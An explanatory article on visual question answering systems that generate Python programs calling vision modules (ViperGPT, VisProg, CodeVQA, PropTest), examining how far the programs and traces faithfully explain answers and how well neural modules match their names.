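# Generated programs as explanations of how multimodal models answer questions about images

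## What does it mean to answer a question about an image by writing a program?

Visual question answering is the task of answering a written question about an image, such as what colour the car is, how many people are sitting, or whether the bowl is to the right of the apple. Most systems are end-to-end models, in which a single neural network takes in the image and the question and outputs an answer with no explicit steps in between. Since about 2022, researchers have also built systems in which a language model writes a short program for each question. The program calls vision models to find objects or check their properties, combines the results using arithmetic and logic, and returns the answer. Because people can read the program and inspect its intermediate values, the designers of these systems often present it as an explanation of the answer as well as a means of getting it.

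The method suits compositional questions, which take several simpler steps to answer. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, give the example "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?" Answering it requires finding the apple, finding the bowl to its left and looking in the bowl for milk. An end-to-end model may or may not do something like this internally. Most tomatoes are red, so a network can learn to answer "red" to questions about the color of tomatoes without making much use of the picture. Hudson and Manning tested a network that never received the images, and it still got 42.1% of their questions right, against 54.1% for strong models that did receive them and 89.3% for people. The answer alone doesn't show whether a network worked through the steps or relied on such patterns. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, complain that end-to-end models leave "no way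 to audit the result of each step".

### The generator and the executor

ViperGPT is the program-writing system that Surís and colleagues built at Columbia University. They describe it in two equations, with notation that they take from an earlier system by Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*:

z = π(q)

r = φ(x, z)

Here q is the question, x the image, z the program and r the result. The function π is the model that writes the program. For ViperGPT, Surís and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI language model for writing code, without further training. The function φ is the executor, which runs the program on the image. It consists of the Python interpreter and the modules, which are functions that a program can call. Most modules contain a neural network, such as an object detector.

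The first equation doesn't include the image x because Codex writes the program from the question alone, before any part of the system has processed the picture. The same question about two different photographs should therefore produce the same program, apart from any randomness in Codex's sampling. The program has to work for whatever picture comes with the question, and it can adapt to the picture only through branches that Codex wrote in advance, such as a line for the case where the detector finds no man. Information specific to the image enters later, through the modules.

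### The muffin program

The first example in *ViperGPT* pairs a photograph of two children with some muffins and the question "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?" Codex writes a five-line program to answer it.

| Line of the program | What the line does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `def execute_command(image):` | Opens the function that the executor will run on the photograph | none yet |
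| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | Wraps the photograph in an object that carries the vision functions | the whole photograph |
| `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` | Runs an object detector and keeps one crop for each muffin it finds | 8 crops |
| `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` | Does the same for children | 2 crops |
| `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))` | Counts both lists, divides and turns the result into text | 4 |

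The right-hand column is the trace, the record of intermediate values the program produces as it runs. The double slash means integer division, which drops any remainder, so nine muffins would also have given 4.

Codex replaced the word "fair" with an even split. Anyone who reads the last line of the code can see that and object to it, for example because one child has already eaten. The count of 8 muffins is harder to check because it comes from a detector. If the detector had missed one muffin, the program would still have run to the end and returned 3. A wrong result like this, with no error message, is a silent error. If the detector had found no children, Python would have stopped at the division by zero, and the error message would have shown that something was wrong.

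### What the program can call

Codex can use `find` in its code because the prompt includes an application programming interface (API), which lists the functions a program may call. For each function, the API gives the input and output types, an explanation in plain English, and usually an example that pairs a question with code. The prompt ends with the question to be answered. Codex continues the text with a Python function, which the system compiles and runs.

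These are the main functions in ViperGPT's API:

| Function | What goes in and what comes out | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | A noun phrase; returns one image crop per match | GLIP, an object detector |
| `exists` | A noun phrase; returns true or false | GLIP |
| `verify_property` | An object and a property; returns true or false | X-VLM, which scores how well a text fits an image |
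| `best_text_match` | A list of phrases; returns the one that fits the image best | X-VLM |
| `best_image_match` | A list of crops and a phrase; returns the crop that fits best | X-VLM |
| `simple_query` | A question about the image; returns a short answer | BLIP-2, a vision-language model |
| `compute_depth` | A crop; returns its median estimated depth | MiDaS, a depth estimator |
| `llm_query` | A question in text, without an image; returns text | GPT-3, a language model |
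| `distance` | Two crops; returns the gap between them in pixels | Plain Python |

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that takes images and text and produces text.

Surís and colleagues give Codex a specification without the full implementation. In the prompt they print, the body of a function is often a single line that calls another function of the same name, and the neural network behind that second function does not appear. They do this because a prompt has limited room and because they want to be able to replace a module without changing how programs get written. Replacing a module also matters to a person reading the program, who has little more to go on than the function names and descriptions given to Codex. If someone puts a better or worse detector behind `find`, the text of the muffin program stays the same, but its answer may change.

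The functions also differ greatly in how much they do. Anybody can check `distance`, which is a formula. `simple_query` sends a question in English to BLIP-2, an end-to-end model as opaque as the ones the program was meant to replace. Some worked examples in the prompt steer Codex towards `simple_query`. For "What is in front of the horse?" the example program is a single call that passes the whole question to BLIP-2, with a comment that questions containing a spatial relation should go there directly. A program like this, which passes the entire question to one VLM and returns the reply, is a direct-query program. It is easy to read, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about how the system reached the answer.

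Most programs fall somewhere between this and the muffins. For the request "Drink with zero alcohol", Codex wrote a loop that finds every drink in the photograph, uses BLIP-2 to identify each one, uses GPT-3 to check whether a drink of that name contains alcohol, and returns the first for which the answer is "no". The trace records the name and GPT-3's answer for each drink the loop reached. If BLIP-2 mistakes a beer for a lemonade, the trace shows the wrong name but not the reason for the mistake.

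How finely a program divides up a question therefore depends on which functions the API offers. Surís and colleagues changed the set of functions from one benchmark to the next. For questions that need outside knowledge, they offered `simple_query` and `llm_query` as the means of getting information, so the steps in those programs mostly pass text between two large neural networks.

### Where the method came from

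The idea of assembling a separate computation for each question is older than language models that write code. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015; published at a conference in 2016) describes a system that runs each question through a grammatical parser and uses the result to connect small neural networks, called modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?" one module marks the red shapes on a heatmap of the image and a second marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks upwards, a fourth keeps the places where both maps are active, and a fifth decides between yes and no. Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules jointly, using only the final answers, so the "red" module had to learn what red looks like from whether the answers were right. The layout of the modules does not fully account for the complete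 system's answers, because the system also used predictions from a second network that read only the question. This network was added partly so that the system could guess "brown" for a bear when the image was of little help.

Johnson and colleagues replaced the parser with a trained generator. It needed some correct programs to learn from, and 9,000 were enough for useful results. The modules still learned from answers. Nearly all of them had the same internal design apart from the number of inputs they took, so only training could make one a colour filter and another a counter.

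In 2022 and 2023, three groups did without this training. They prompted a large language model to write the program and used networks that others had already trained for standard tasks as the modules. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, in which GPT-3 reads a few instructions paired with handwritten programs and writes a new program "without observing the image or its content". A VisProg program is a list of calls to any of 20 modules, with one call per line. The interpreter saves a picture of each step's inputs and outputs and joins these pictures into a page that Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. ViperGPT replaced the list of calls with unrestricted Python, including loops and conditions.

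CodeVQA, introduced in *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023), also generates Python, with just three visual functions: one answers a question about an image, one locates an object, and one picks the matching image out of a set. The first is itself a five-step procedure. It samples patches of the image that seem relevant to the question, captions them and has a language model answer from the captions, but the program shows only a single function call. If the code crashes, CodeVQA falls back on passing the original question to the question-answering function and returning its answer, so the program a user might read played no part in producing that answer.

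From 2025, models began to see the image before writing the code. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3 and o4-mini, two models since withdrawn from ChatGPT, which crop, zoom and rotate pictures while reasoning, "without relying on separate specialized models". In one of OpenAI's examples, o3 loads a photograph of a notebook, finds the writing upside down, rotates the image and crops it to read the text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*, the models choose which tools to use and when. The two equations do not describe this arrangement, because the generator takes x as well as q, it can write more code after receiving the earlier code's output, and the answer comes from the model rather than from the last line of a program.

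### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from five sets of test questions. The most artificial is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which pairs computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with machine-generated questions such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Each question comes with a correct program that computes the reference answer from the known contents of the scene. A system's answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer.

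GQA, by Hudson and Manning, applies the idea to real photographs. Its questions come from human descriptions of the objects in each picture and how they relate, and each question again has a program attached. For example, the program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the table, checks that it is white, finds the apple on it and looks up the apple's colour. The expected answer is usually a word or two, and accuracy is the share of questions for which a system gives that answer.

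In NLVR2, a system must decide whether a sentence is true or false of a pair of photographs. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) collected the sentences for *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, including "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction." Annotators wrote each sentence to be true of some pairs and false of others, so a system that ignores the images will be right about half the time.

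In RefCOCO, the answer is a location in the image instead of a word. The system gets a phrase such as "the second man from the left" and has to draw a box around the right object. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) sets the usual criterion, which counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half the total area the two cover. A companion set, RefCOCO+, excludes location words, so its phrases describe only appearance. In both sets, the part called testA contains pictures with several people.

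The last, V\*Bench, tests small details in large photographs. *V* (2023) describes 191 images, averaging 2246 by 1582 pixels, with 115 questions about an attribute such as colour or material and 76 about the relative position of two objects. All the questions are multiple choice and scored by accuracy. Many VLMs shrink an image before processing it, which can erase the object the question is about, so the benchmark is a natural test for systems that crop and zoom.

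Accuracy on all five depends only on the final answer or the final box, so a flawed program scores the same as a sound one if both return the same result.

### The claim

Surís and colleagues list interpretability first among their method's advantages, saying that "all the steps are explicit as code function calls" with "intermediate values that can be inspected". Gupta and Kembhavi likewise say that VisProg's users can check a program's logic and examine its intermediate outputs, and they add that users can step in and correct the reasoning. Subramanian and colleagues base their claim on CodeVQA's modules, which they call "frozen and thus interpretable". This is a larger claim than the others. Freezing a network stops later training from changing what it does, but doesn't show how the network does it.

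A reader of the muffin program can confirm that the system divided one count by another. By comparing the eight crops with the photograph, the reader can also check that each crop holds a muffin and that no muffin is missing. The program doesn't show how GLIP got from pixels to those crops, which is where most of the visual processing happened, so it is an open question how much of the process behind an answer the program and its trace capture. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches that process its faithfulness, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Code with descriptive function names is plausible almost automatically, since `find("muffin")` reads the same whether the detector returned muffins or bread rolls. Surís and colleagues argue that their system is also faithful by construction, because Python computes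 the final result directly from the intermediate values.

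## What does running the program guarantee about how the answer was reached?

Surís and colleagues write that ViperGPT "guarantees faithfulness by construction", in contrast to neural module networks, whose joint training can leave a module doing something other than its intended job. Later in the paper they make the stronger claim that the intermediate values give "a fully faithful interpretation of how the model came to its answer".

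That second statement is too strong, because running the program shows only how the intermediate values were combined into the answer. It doesn't show why Codex generated that program or how each module produced its value.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility predates these systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate why it matters with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

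They are also wary of designers who call a method inherently interpretable, which they say is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention, a set of weights inside a network. Some researchers read these weights as a built-in record of which words mattered, but later work cast doubt on that reading. "Faithfulness by construction" is the same kind of claim, so it needs testing too.

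Under two of their rules for such tests, people shouldn't judge faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because they end up measuring plausibility, and the test shouldn't rely on correct answers, because an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. So neither readable code nor a good score on GQA is evidence that a program is faithful. A bad program can also be a faithful explanation. Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024), in *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, describe a program for "return the second person from the right" that sorts the people along the horizontal axis and then takes the second entry in the list instead of the second-last. The program returns the wrong person, but it accurately explains how the system picked that person.

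Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called fidelity that suits programs well. It applies to explanations that can make decisions themselves, and measures how often those decisions match the model's. A generated program passes whenever the system's answer came from running it, because the explanation is then the computation itself. This central part of the claim by Surís and colleagues is sound, and few other kinds of explanation are identical to the computation they explain.

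Another test that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature counts a method as unfaithful if it produces different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Program generators routinely do this. *ViUniT* (2025), which introduces a way to test generated programs on artificial images, samples with a lot of randomness to get varied programs. Two programs for one question may reach the same answer by different routes, but each computed the answer in its own run. The test rests on the assumption that the model stays fixed while its explanations vary. Here the program is part of the model, so the model changes when the program does.

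Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be completely faithful, because explanations simplify and so will depart from what the model did on some inputs. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, such as how faithful a method is on a given task or group of inputs. This approach suits generated programs, where the guarantee is complete for some steps, absent for others, and varies from question to question.

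### Counting black cats

*Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) illustrates ViperGPT with the question "How many black cats are in the image?" The example program calls `find('cat')`, keeps each crop for which `verify_property('cat', 'black')` returns true, and returns the number of crops kept.

Someone who receives the answer "2" may want to know why the system used this program, how the program's steps led to 2, or how the vision models decided what was a cat and what was black. To separate these questions, suppose the detector proposes four regions of a photograph, `find` keeps those that score at least 0.50, and `verify_property` returns true when a second network gives "black" a score of at least 0.60.

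| Region | Box (left, lower, right, upper) | Score for "cat" | Kept by `find`? | Score for "black" | `verify_property` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60, 180, 210 | 0.91 | yes | 0.88 | true |
| B | 220, 55, 350, 190 | 0.84 | yes | 0.63 | true |
| C | 400, 70, 520, 200 | 0.77 | yes | 0.21 | false |
| D | 560, 80, 610, 130 | 0.46 | no | not computed | not called |

Regions A and B pass both tests, so the program returns 2. If B's score for "black" drops from 0.63 to 0.57, `verify_property` returns false, the list shrinks to one crop and the answer becomes 1. If A's score drops from 0.88 to 0.70, the answer stays 2, because 0.70 is still above the threshold. If D's score for "cat" rises from 0.46 to 0.52, the program has a fourth cat to check, and the answer becomes 3 if that region also passes the test for "black".

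Running the program guarantees that the answer follows from the module outputs by rules a reader can check. The reader can also work out by hand how a change to any output would affect the answer. This is an advantage over an end-to-end model, which has no list of cats to edit.

Surís and colleagues used the same property to measure how much each module matters. They replaced a module's output with an uninformative default, for example by making `find` return the whole image, and recorded how far performance fell on the questions whose programs used it. On RefCOCO, the vision modules and the Python operations were about equally important. The experiment is good evidence that the answers depend on the steps in the code, at least on average, but it doesn't show how any module computes its output.

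### What happens inside a module

An ordinary trace would contain less than the table above. `verify_property` returns only true or false, so a reader would see that cat B failed but not that it failed by 0.03. Even the score wouldn't explain the failure, since cat B might be dark brown or half in shadow. A passing score can mislead too, because the network might have responded to a black cushion in the same crop. Finding the actual cause would require investigating the network itself, and the program helps only by identifying which network to investigate and which crop to give it.

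Python runs each step exactly, but it passes a vision module's errors on to later steps. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) describes cases in which ViperGPT's detector misdetected digits and later steps turned the error into a wrong answer. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) traces most of VisProg's errors to its vision models. When a module's output is not what its name suggests, the program still shows correctly how the steps were combined, but a reader who takes `black_cat_patches` to mean "crops of black cats" will believe something false.

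### Why this program?

A successful run doesn't show why Codex wrote the program either. Codex could have called `find('black cat')` and counted the results, just as an example in ViperGPT's prompt searches for "black cup" in a single call. That program would give a different count on some photographs. Both programs interpret the question reasonably, and the code doesn't record how Codex chose between them.

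The prompt partly explains why a program has the structure it does. Stanic and colleagues report that ViperGPT's public code scores 46.7 on RefCOCO without examples written for that benchmark and 60.5 with them, so the examples evidently change what the generator writes. In CodeVQA, the examples vary by question. Subramanian and colleagues wrote programs for 50 training questions per benchmark, and for each new question about a single image, their system puts the 12 most similar questions and their programs into the prompt. A program may therefore have a particular structure because the question resembled one that somebody had already solved that way.

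Sometimes the reason for a program's logic appears only in the prompt. Surís and colleagues gave Codex the request "Return the car that is on the correct lane" twice, once with a comment that the picture was taken in the US and once with a comment that it was taken in the UK. The first program selects a car whose centre is to the right of the image's centre, and the second selects one whose centre is to the left. Neither program refers to the side of the road people drive on. A reader could reconstruct the reason from a log that included the full prompt, but the log still wouldn't show how Codex got from the prompt to the program, because Codex is also a neural network.

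### What the generator cannot have seen

There is one suspicion about the generator that the design does rule out. A model that has both the image and the question could settle on an answer first and then write an explanation to fit. In ViperGPT and CodeVQA it can't, because the generator never receives the image. In the notation of ViperGPT's equations, with P for probability,

P(z | q, x) = P(z | q)

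Codex receives no information about what the photograph shows, so the photograph doesn't affect how likely it is to write a particular program for a given question. It therefore cannot have written the black-cats program to justify the answer 2. A reader can point to each line where information about the photograph enters the program.

The equation allows Codex to build in guesses from the wording of the question, and the examples in ViperGPT's prompt encourage this. For "black cup on top of the table", the example program treats the whole image as the table if the detector finds no table. If no cup passes the test for being on top of it, the program returns the first cup the detector found, so the user gets a box around a cup either way. Codex can learn without seeing a photograph that images paired with questions about a cup usually contain one. Hudson and Manning's network without images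 showed on GQA that guesses of this kind can be right surprisingly often.

The equation doesn't restrict the modules either. BLIP-2, the VLM behind `simple_query`, gets the image and whatever question Codex wrote. If Codex passes on the user's whole question about the colour of a tomato, BLIP-2 can answer "red" because it learned in training that tomatoes are usually red, without relying on the image.

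Some later additions to the method also give the generator a little information about the image. In what Stanic and colleagues call self-debugging, when a program crashes, the system gives the generator its earlier code and the error message, which can depend on the image. A division by zero in the muffin program from *ViperGPT*, for example, would mean that the detector had found no children, and the second program would take account of that. An error message usually contains too little information to reveal the answer, but the new program is no longer strictly independent of the image.

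Choosing a program by its output is a more serious problem. *ViUniT* includes a comparison setup that generates up to five programs for a question and takes the most common answer. A program shown after such a vote was selected partly for its answer, even though Codex or any other generator wrote it without seeing the image. A log of a voting system would therefore have to include the losing programs and their answers. ViUniT's own method avoids the problem by scoring the candidates on artificially generated images, so the photograph doesn't affect which program is chosen. The argument doesn't apply at all to generators that see the image before they write, such as o3.

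### The difference from written reasoning

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes in ordinary text on the way to an answer. For the cats, a VLM might write that there are three cats, that two of them are black, and that the answer is therefore 2. This text resembles a trace, but no interpreter computes the answer from the steps. The same network generates both the steps and the answer, with the photograph and the question available throughout, so it may have got the 2 directly from the picture or from a tendency to answer "2" to such questions. If someone changed the text to say that only one cat was black, the network might answer 1 or might still answer 2, and they would have to run it to find out.

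Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a related but weaker kind of explanation, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decision in text. They say that plausibility dominates in that setting and faithfulness isn't guaranteed. A chain of thought has a somewhat better claim to faithfulness because it comes before the answer and can influence it, although it doesn't have to.

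Khandelwal and colleagues' Successive Prompting falls between a chain of thought and a program. The language model InstructGPT generates follow-up questions one at a time, and BLIP-2 answers each from the image, until InstructGPT answers the original question. A reader can inspect every reply from BLIP-2, just as in a trace. InstructGPT doesn't receive the image, so it can't get the answer directly from it. But it can still base its answer on the question's wording instead of BLIP-2's replies, and there is no code to show whether it did.

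An executed program can also leave the final answer to a language model. One of the examples in *ViperGPT* asks what the founder of one car brand would say to the founder of another, and the program's last line sends that question to GPT-3 with the founders' names filled in. Running the program guarantees which names went into the question, but it guarantees nothing about the reply. For multiple-choice questions, Khandelwal and colleagues had to add a step after the program in which InstructGPT picks the option most similar to the program's output, because that output might not match any of the options. If a program returned "2" and the options were "one", "three" and "several", a language model would make the final decision, and readers could notice this only if a log included the program's own output next to the chosen option.

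So a program differs sharply from written reasoning when it ends by counting the items in a list, but hardly at all when it ends by using a language model to produce the answer.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Direct-query programs are the clearest case of an explanation that is faithful but gives almost no information. The program for the horse question correctly shows that the answer came from BLIP-2, but not how BLIP-2 reached it. Khandelwal and colleagues note that when they left ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 as a module, the programs often consisted of a single call to it. A log can do little more than record the exact question and crop that BLIP-2 received and label the answer as the unexplained output of a VLM.

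A longer program can also contain a direct query in one of its branches. ViperGPT's example program for "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?" compares the horizontal positions of the man and each backpack, but if the detector finds no man, it sends the whole question to BLIP-2. The code is the same in both cases, so the log has to show which branch ran. For questions that need outside knowledge, the worked example produces two guesses. It gets the first by querying BLIP-2 about what is being done in the picture and giving the result to GPT-3, and the second by sending BLIP-2 the original question. It then passes both to the function `process_guesses`. Without a record of both guesses and the final choice, a reader can't tell whether the step-by-step part contributed anything.

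CodeVQA's question-answering function uses a language model that answers from captions, but the program does not show those captions. In one example, Subramanian and colleagues print the program next to a rival method's captions and note that CodeVQA also generated captions, which they omit. The captions are the only visual evidence the language model received, so a log of that call should include them.

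Thresholds raise a different problem, because they affect the answer from outside the program. In *ViUniT*, whose API descends from ViperGPT's, the detector has a threshold of 0.2 and the network that matches images to text has one of 0.8. Neither number appears in a generated program, so changing either could change the count of black cats without changing the code. Stanic and colleagues automate such changes in a procedure called self-tuning. If a run fails because the detector found nothing, the system lowers the detector's threshold and runs the code again. They suggest the same treatment for filters like "blue" in "blue ball", which compare the word with each crop and keep the crops above a similarity threshold. The log would need to include the thresholds used, the scores of all candidates (including the rejected ones) and any earlier attempts. The reader of the black-cats trace could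 then see that region D fell 0.04 below the threshold.

Khandelwal and colleagues point out that a program may return either text from a module or a string that the generator wrote into the code. The backpack program has two lines that return "no". One runs if the detector finds no backpack, and the other runs if every backpack it found is on the wrong side of the man. Someone checking the answer should look for a missed backpack in the first case and compare positions in the second, so the log should identify the line that returned the answer.

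The log should also contain the code as it ran. Surís and colleagues say in a footnote that they removed comments and error handling from the programs they print but left the logic unchanged. That is reasonable in a paper, but error handling determines what happens when a detector finds nothing, which is often what a reader needs to know. Codex's original muffin program may well have had a line for photographs without children.

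Fallbacks, such as the one CodeVQA uses after a crash, are the one case in which the displayed program is not the explanation. The program fails the fidelity test outright because it did not determine the answer.

How often this happens depends on the system and the questions. In *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes tests for the answer before it writes the program. For "What kind of cuisine is this?" the tests check that the answer is one or two words long and that a language model classifies it as a type of cuisine. If the program crashes or its result fails a test, the system uses BLIP-2's answer instead, or GLIP's box if the task is to locate something. Koo and colleagues counted the errors that trigger this fallback when Llama 3 8B, a small open model, generates the code. One of their benchmarks, A-OKVQA, has questions that require common sense or outside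 knowledge.

| Benchmark | ViperGPT: share of programs with an error | PropTest: share with an error or failed test |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| A-OKVQA | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| RefCOCO | 5.0% | 15.4% |
| RefCOCO+ | 7.6% | 19.8% |

PropTest's tests make it more accurate, and the fallback adds to the gain. On GQA, it scored 43.8% without a fallback and 46.1% with one. But on RefCOCO+, almost one in five of its boxes came from the fallback model, GLIP, instead of the program, compared with about one in thirteen for ViperGPT. Koo and colleagues say PropTest improves interpretability because a failed test indicates what went wrong. That is fair if the user can see the failed test. If the interface shows only the program and the answer, the extra checking makes the explanation wrong more often, because more answers come from the fallback.

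Unfamiliar types of question also make errors more common. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 2% of ViperGPT's programs for GQA ended in an error, compared with 21% for ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. *ViUniT* reports its main results without a fallback and counts a crash as a failure, to judge the programs themselves, but notes that fallbacks are common in the literature. A system that uses a fallback can still report accurately how it reached an answer, but its log has to give the error or the failed test, name the model that answered instead, record the question that model received, and mark the program as not having produced the answer.

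## Do the modules do what their names say?

When a program contains a call such as `find[dogs]`, a reader expects the result to be the dogs in the picture. Nothing in a neural module network enforces this, because the modules learn only from the final answers, and a network can answer correctly even if its `find` module does something else. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) measured how well modules do what their names say.

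"Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks" introduced and measured module-wise faithfulness. A network has this property if each module's output is close to what a person reading the program would expect. Without it, a reader can't predict the intermediate results from the program or tell which module caused a wrong answer.

### Scoring modules against hand-drawn boxes

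The main experiment used NLVR2, the benchmark of true-or-false sentences about pairs of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`, which counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two numbers are equal. An object detector first proposes 36 boxes per photograph. The `find` module then gives each box a probability of containing a dog, and `filter` should lower that probability for dogs that aren't black. The `with-relation` module keeps objects that stand in some relation to others, and `relocate` moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue.

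Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every sentence so that parsing errors wouldn't lower the modules' scores. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have returned. A proposed box aligns with a hand-drawn one if they meet RefCOCO's overlap criterion, and a module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that align with a hand-drawn box, recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that align with a selected box, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

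Suppose a photograph shows three dogs and `find` selects four boxes, with two on the first dog, one on the second and one on a cushion. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The best possible selection from the proposed boxes averages 0.89 rather than 1, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that fits an object.

The most accurate module network got 71.2% of the answers right, compared with 71.7% for LXMERT, the end-to-end model it was built on. But the module network's faithfulness F1 was 0.11. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the right number, three.

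### How one module takes over another's work

The cause is largely that network's counting module, Layer-count, which weights each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds them up and passes the total through small neural networks that output a number. Because it receives the visual features, Layer-count can learn to recognise dogs itself. If it does, the answers will be right whatever `find` returns, so training does little to improve `find`.

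Subramanian and colleagues tried the opposite extreme with Sum-count, which adds up the probabilities:

count = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Sum-count has no parameters to train and no access to the image. Raising any box's probability by 0.1 raises the count by 0.1. When the count is too high, training can correct it only by lowering the probabilities from `find` and `filter`, the modules that should be doing the recognition.

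Because Sum-count only adds up probabilities, it can miscount. If `filter` gives twenty boxes a probability of 5% each, Sum-count returns a count of one when there is probably no object. It also counts overlapping boxes separately, so two boxes on the same dog with probabilities of 0.9 each give a count of 1.8. A third design, Graph-count, uses fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. It doesn't use the visual features either.

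| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, `find` | F1, `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pretrained `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
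| Best possible selection of boxes | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

One module can also do another's work because of how words are represented. In `filter[red](find[car])`, the `find` module should get only the word "car". But LXMERT represents each word in the context of its sentence, so the vector for "car" may also encode that the car is red. `find` can then select only the red cars, leaving nothing for `filter` to remove. In another example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a photograph. Subramanian and colleagues presume that the module was also using the word "eating" from the sentence, and so was searching for llamas that were eating.

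To fix this, they blanked out all the other words before computing the vector. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The modules found more of the right objects (recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51) but also selected more wrong boxes, so precision dropped from 0.37 to 0.29.

A second remedy was to train `find` and `filter` in advance on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?" People had already marked the objects in the GQA photographs, so the training could reward the right boxes as well as the right answer. This raised faithfulness to 0.36 without reducing accuracy, but it requires hand-drawn labels. With both remedies, the network reached a faithfulness of 0.47, and its accuracy was 2.5 points lower than Layer-count's.

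That is still only about half of what was possible, and leakage isn't the only reason. `find[dogs]` scored 0.71 on average, against 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.05 for a safety pin. A module that can't recognise safety pins gets the same low score as one whose work another module has taken over. The metric therefore measures how far the program would mislead a reader, but not why. The remedies also didn't help every module. `relocate` scored 0.27 with Layer-count and 0.21 with both remedies. It often has to find small things, such as tongues and spots, which are also hard for people to draw boxes around.

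The figure of 0.11 is also partly due to the scoring rule. Layer-count's average precision and average recall were both 0.39, but Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example before averaging, so an example scored well only if its precision and recall were both high. When they averaged over every use of a module instead, Layer-count scored 0.39 and the best network 0.55. When they penalised a selected box only if it missed every hand-drawn box entirely, the scores were 0.25 and 0.62. Layer-count came last under every rule, so the top and bottom of the ranking are reliable, but the size of the gap between them depends on the rule.

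### The same trade in text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the exercise on DROP, a set of questions about written passages that often need sorting or arithmetic. Here the modules select words instead of boxes, and the faithfulness score falls as they give more probability to the right words, so lower is better. Adding training labels for some of the modules' outputs improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5. Answer quality, measured by F1 score, rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7.

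The choice of modules also mattered. A network without modules for sorting and comparing scored 8.4. Its program for finding the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game could only call `find[touchdown]`, so that module had to learn to pick out the longest one itself.

Another module, `extract-answer`, reads an answer directly from the question and the passage, and a program can consist of nothing else. Removing it improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The module helps with questions that the other modules can't express. But whenever a program uses it, the more interpretable modules get no training, and the shared text encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. ViperGPT's `simple_query` also lets a program bypass the other modules, but it can't make them worse because ViperGPT doesn't train them.

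Results conflict on whether faithful modules generalize better to new kinds of question. On NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues tested networks on programs that were longer than those in training, had more filters, or combined two modules never seen together. The faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On DROP, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

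The DROP gain is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the supervised network also received extra labels that could have improved its answers directly. The NLVR2 comparison is confounded in the opposite direction, since Layer-count is also the most flexible network and may generalise well for that reason. So how well a program describes what its modules do is better treated separately from how well the system will work on new questions.

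### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even if sum-count counts perfectly, it can show only that the joint output of `find` and `filter` was wrong, not which of the two should change. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) developed a general theory of this kind of failure for systems in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and a logical rule derives the answer from them. If the network fits the training answers as well as any network could, but with the wrong concepts, it has learned what they call a reasoning shortcut.

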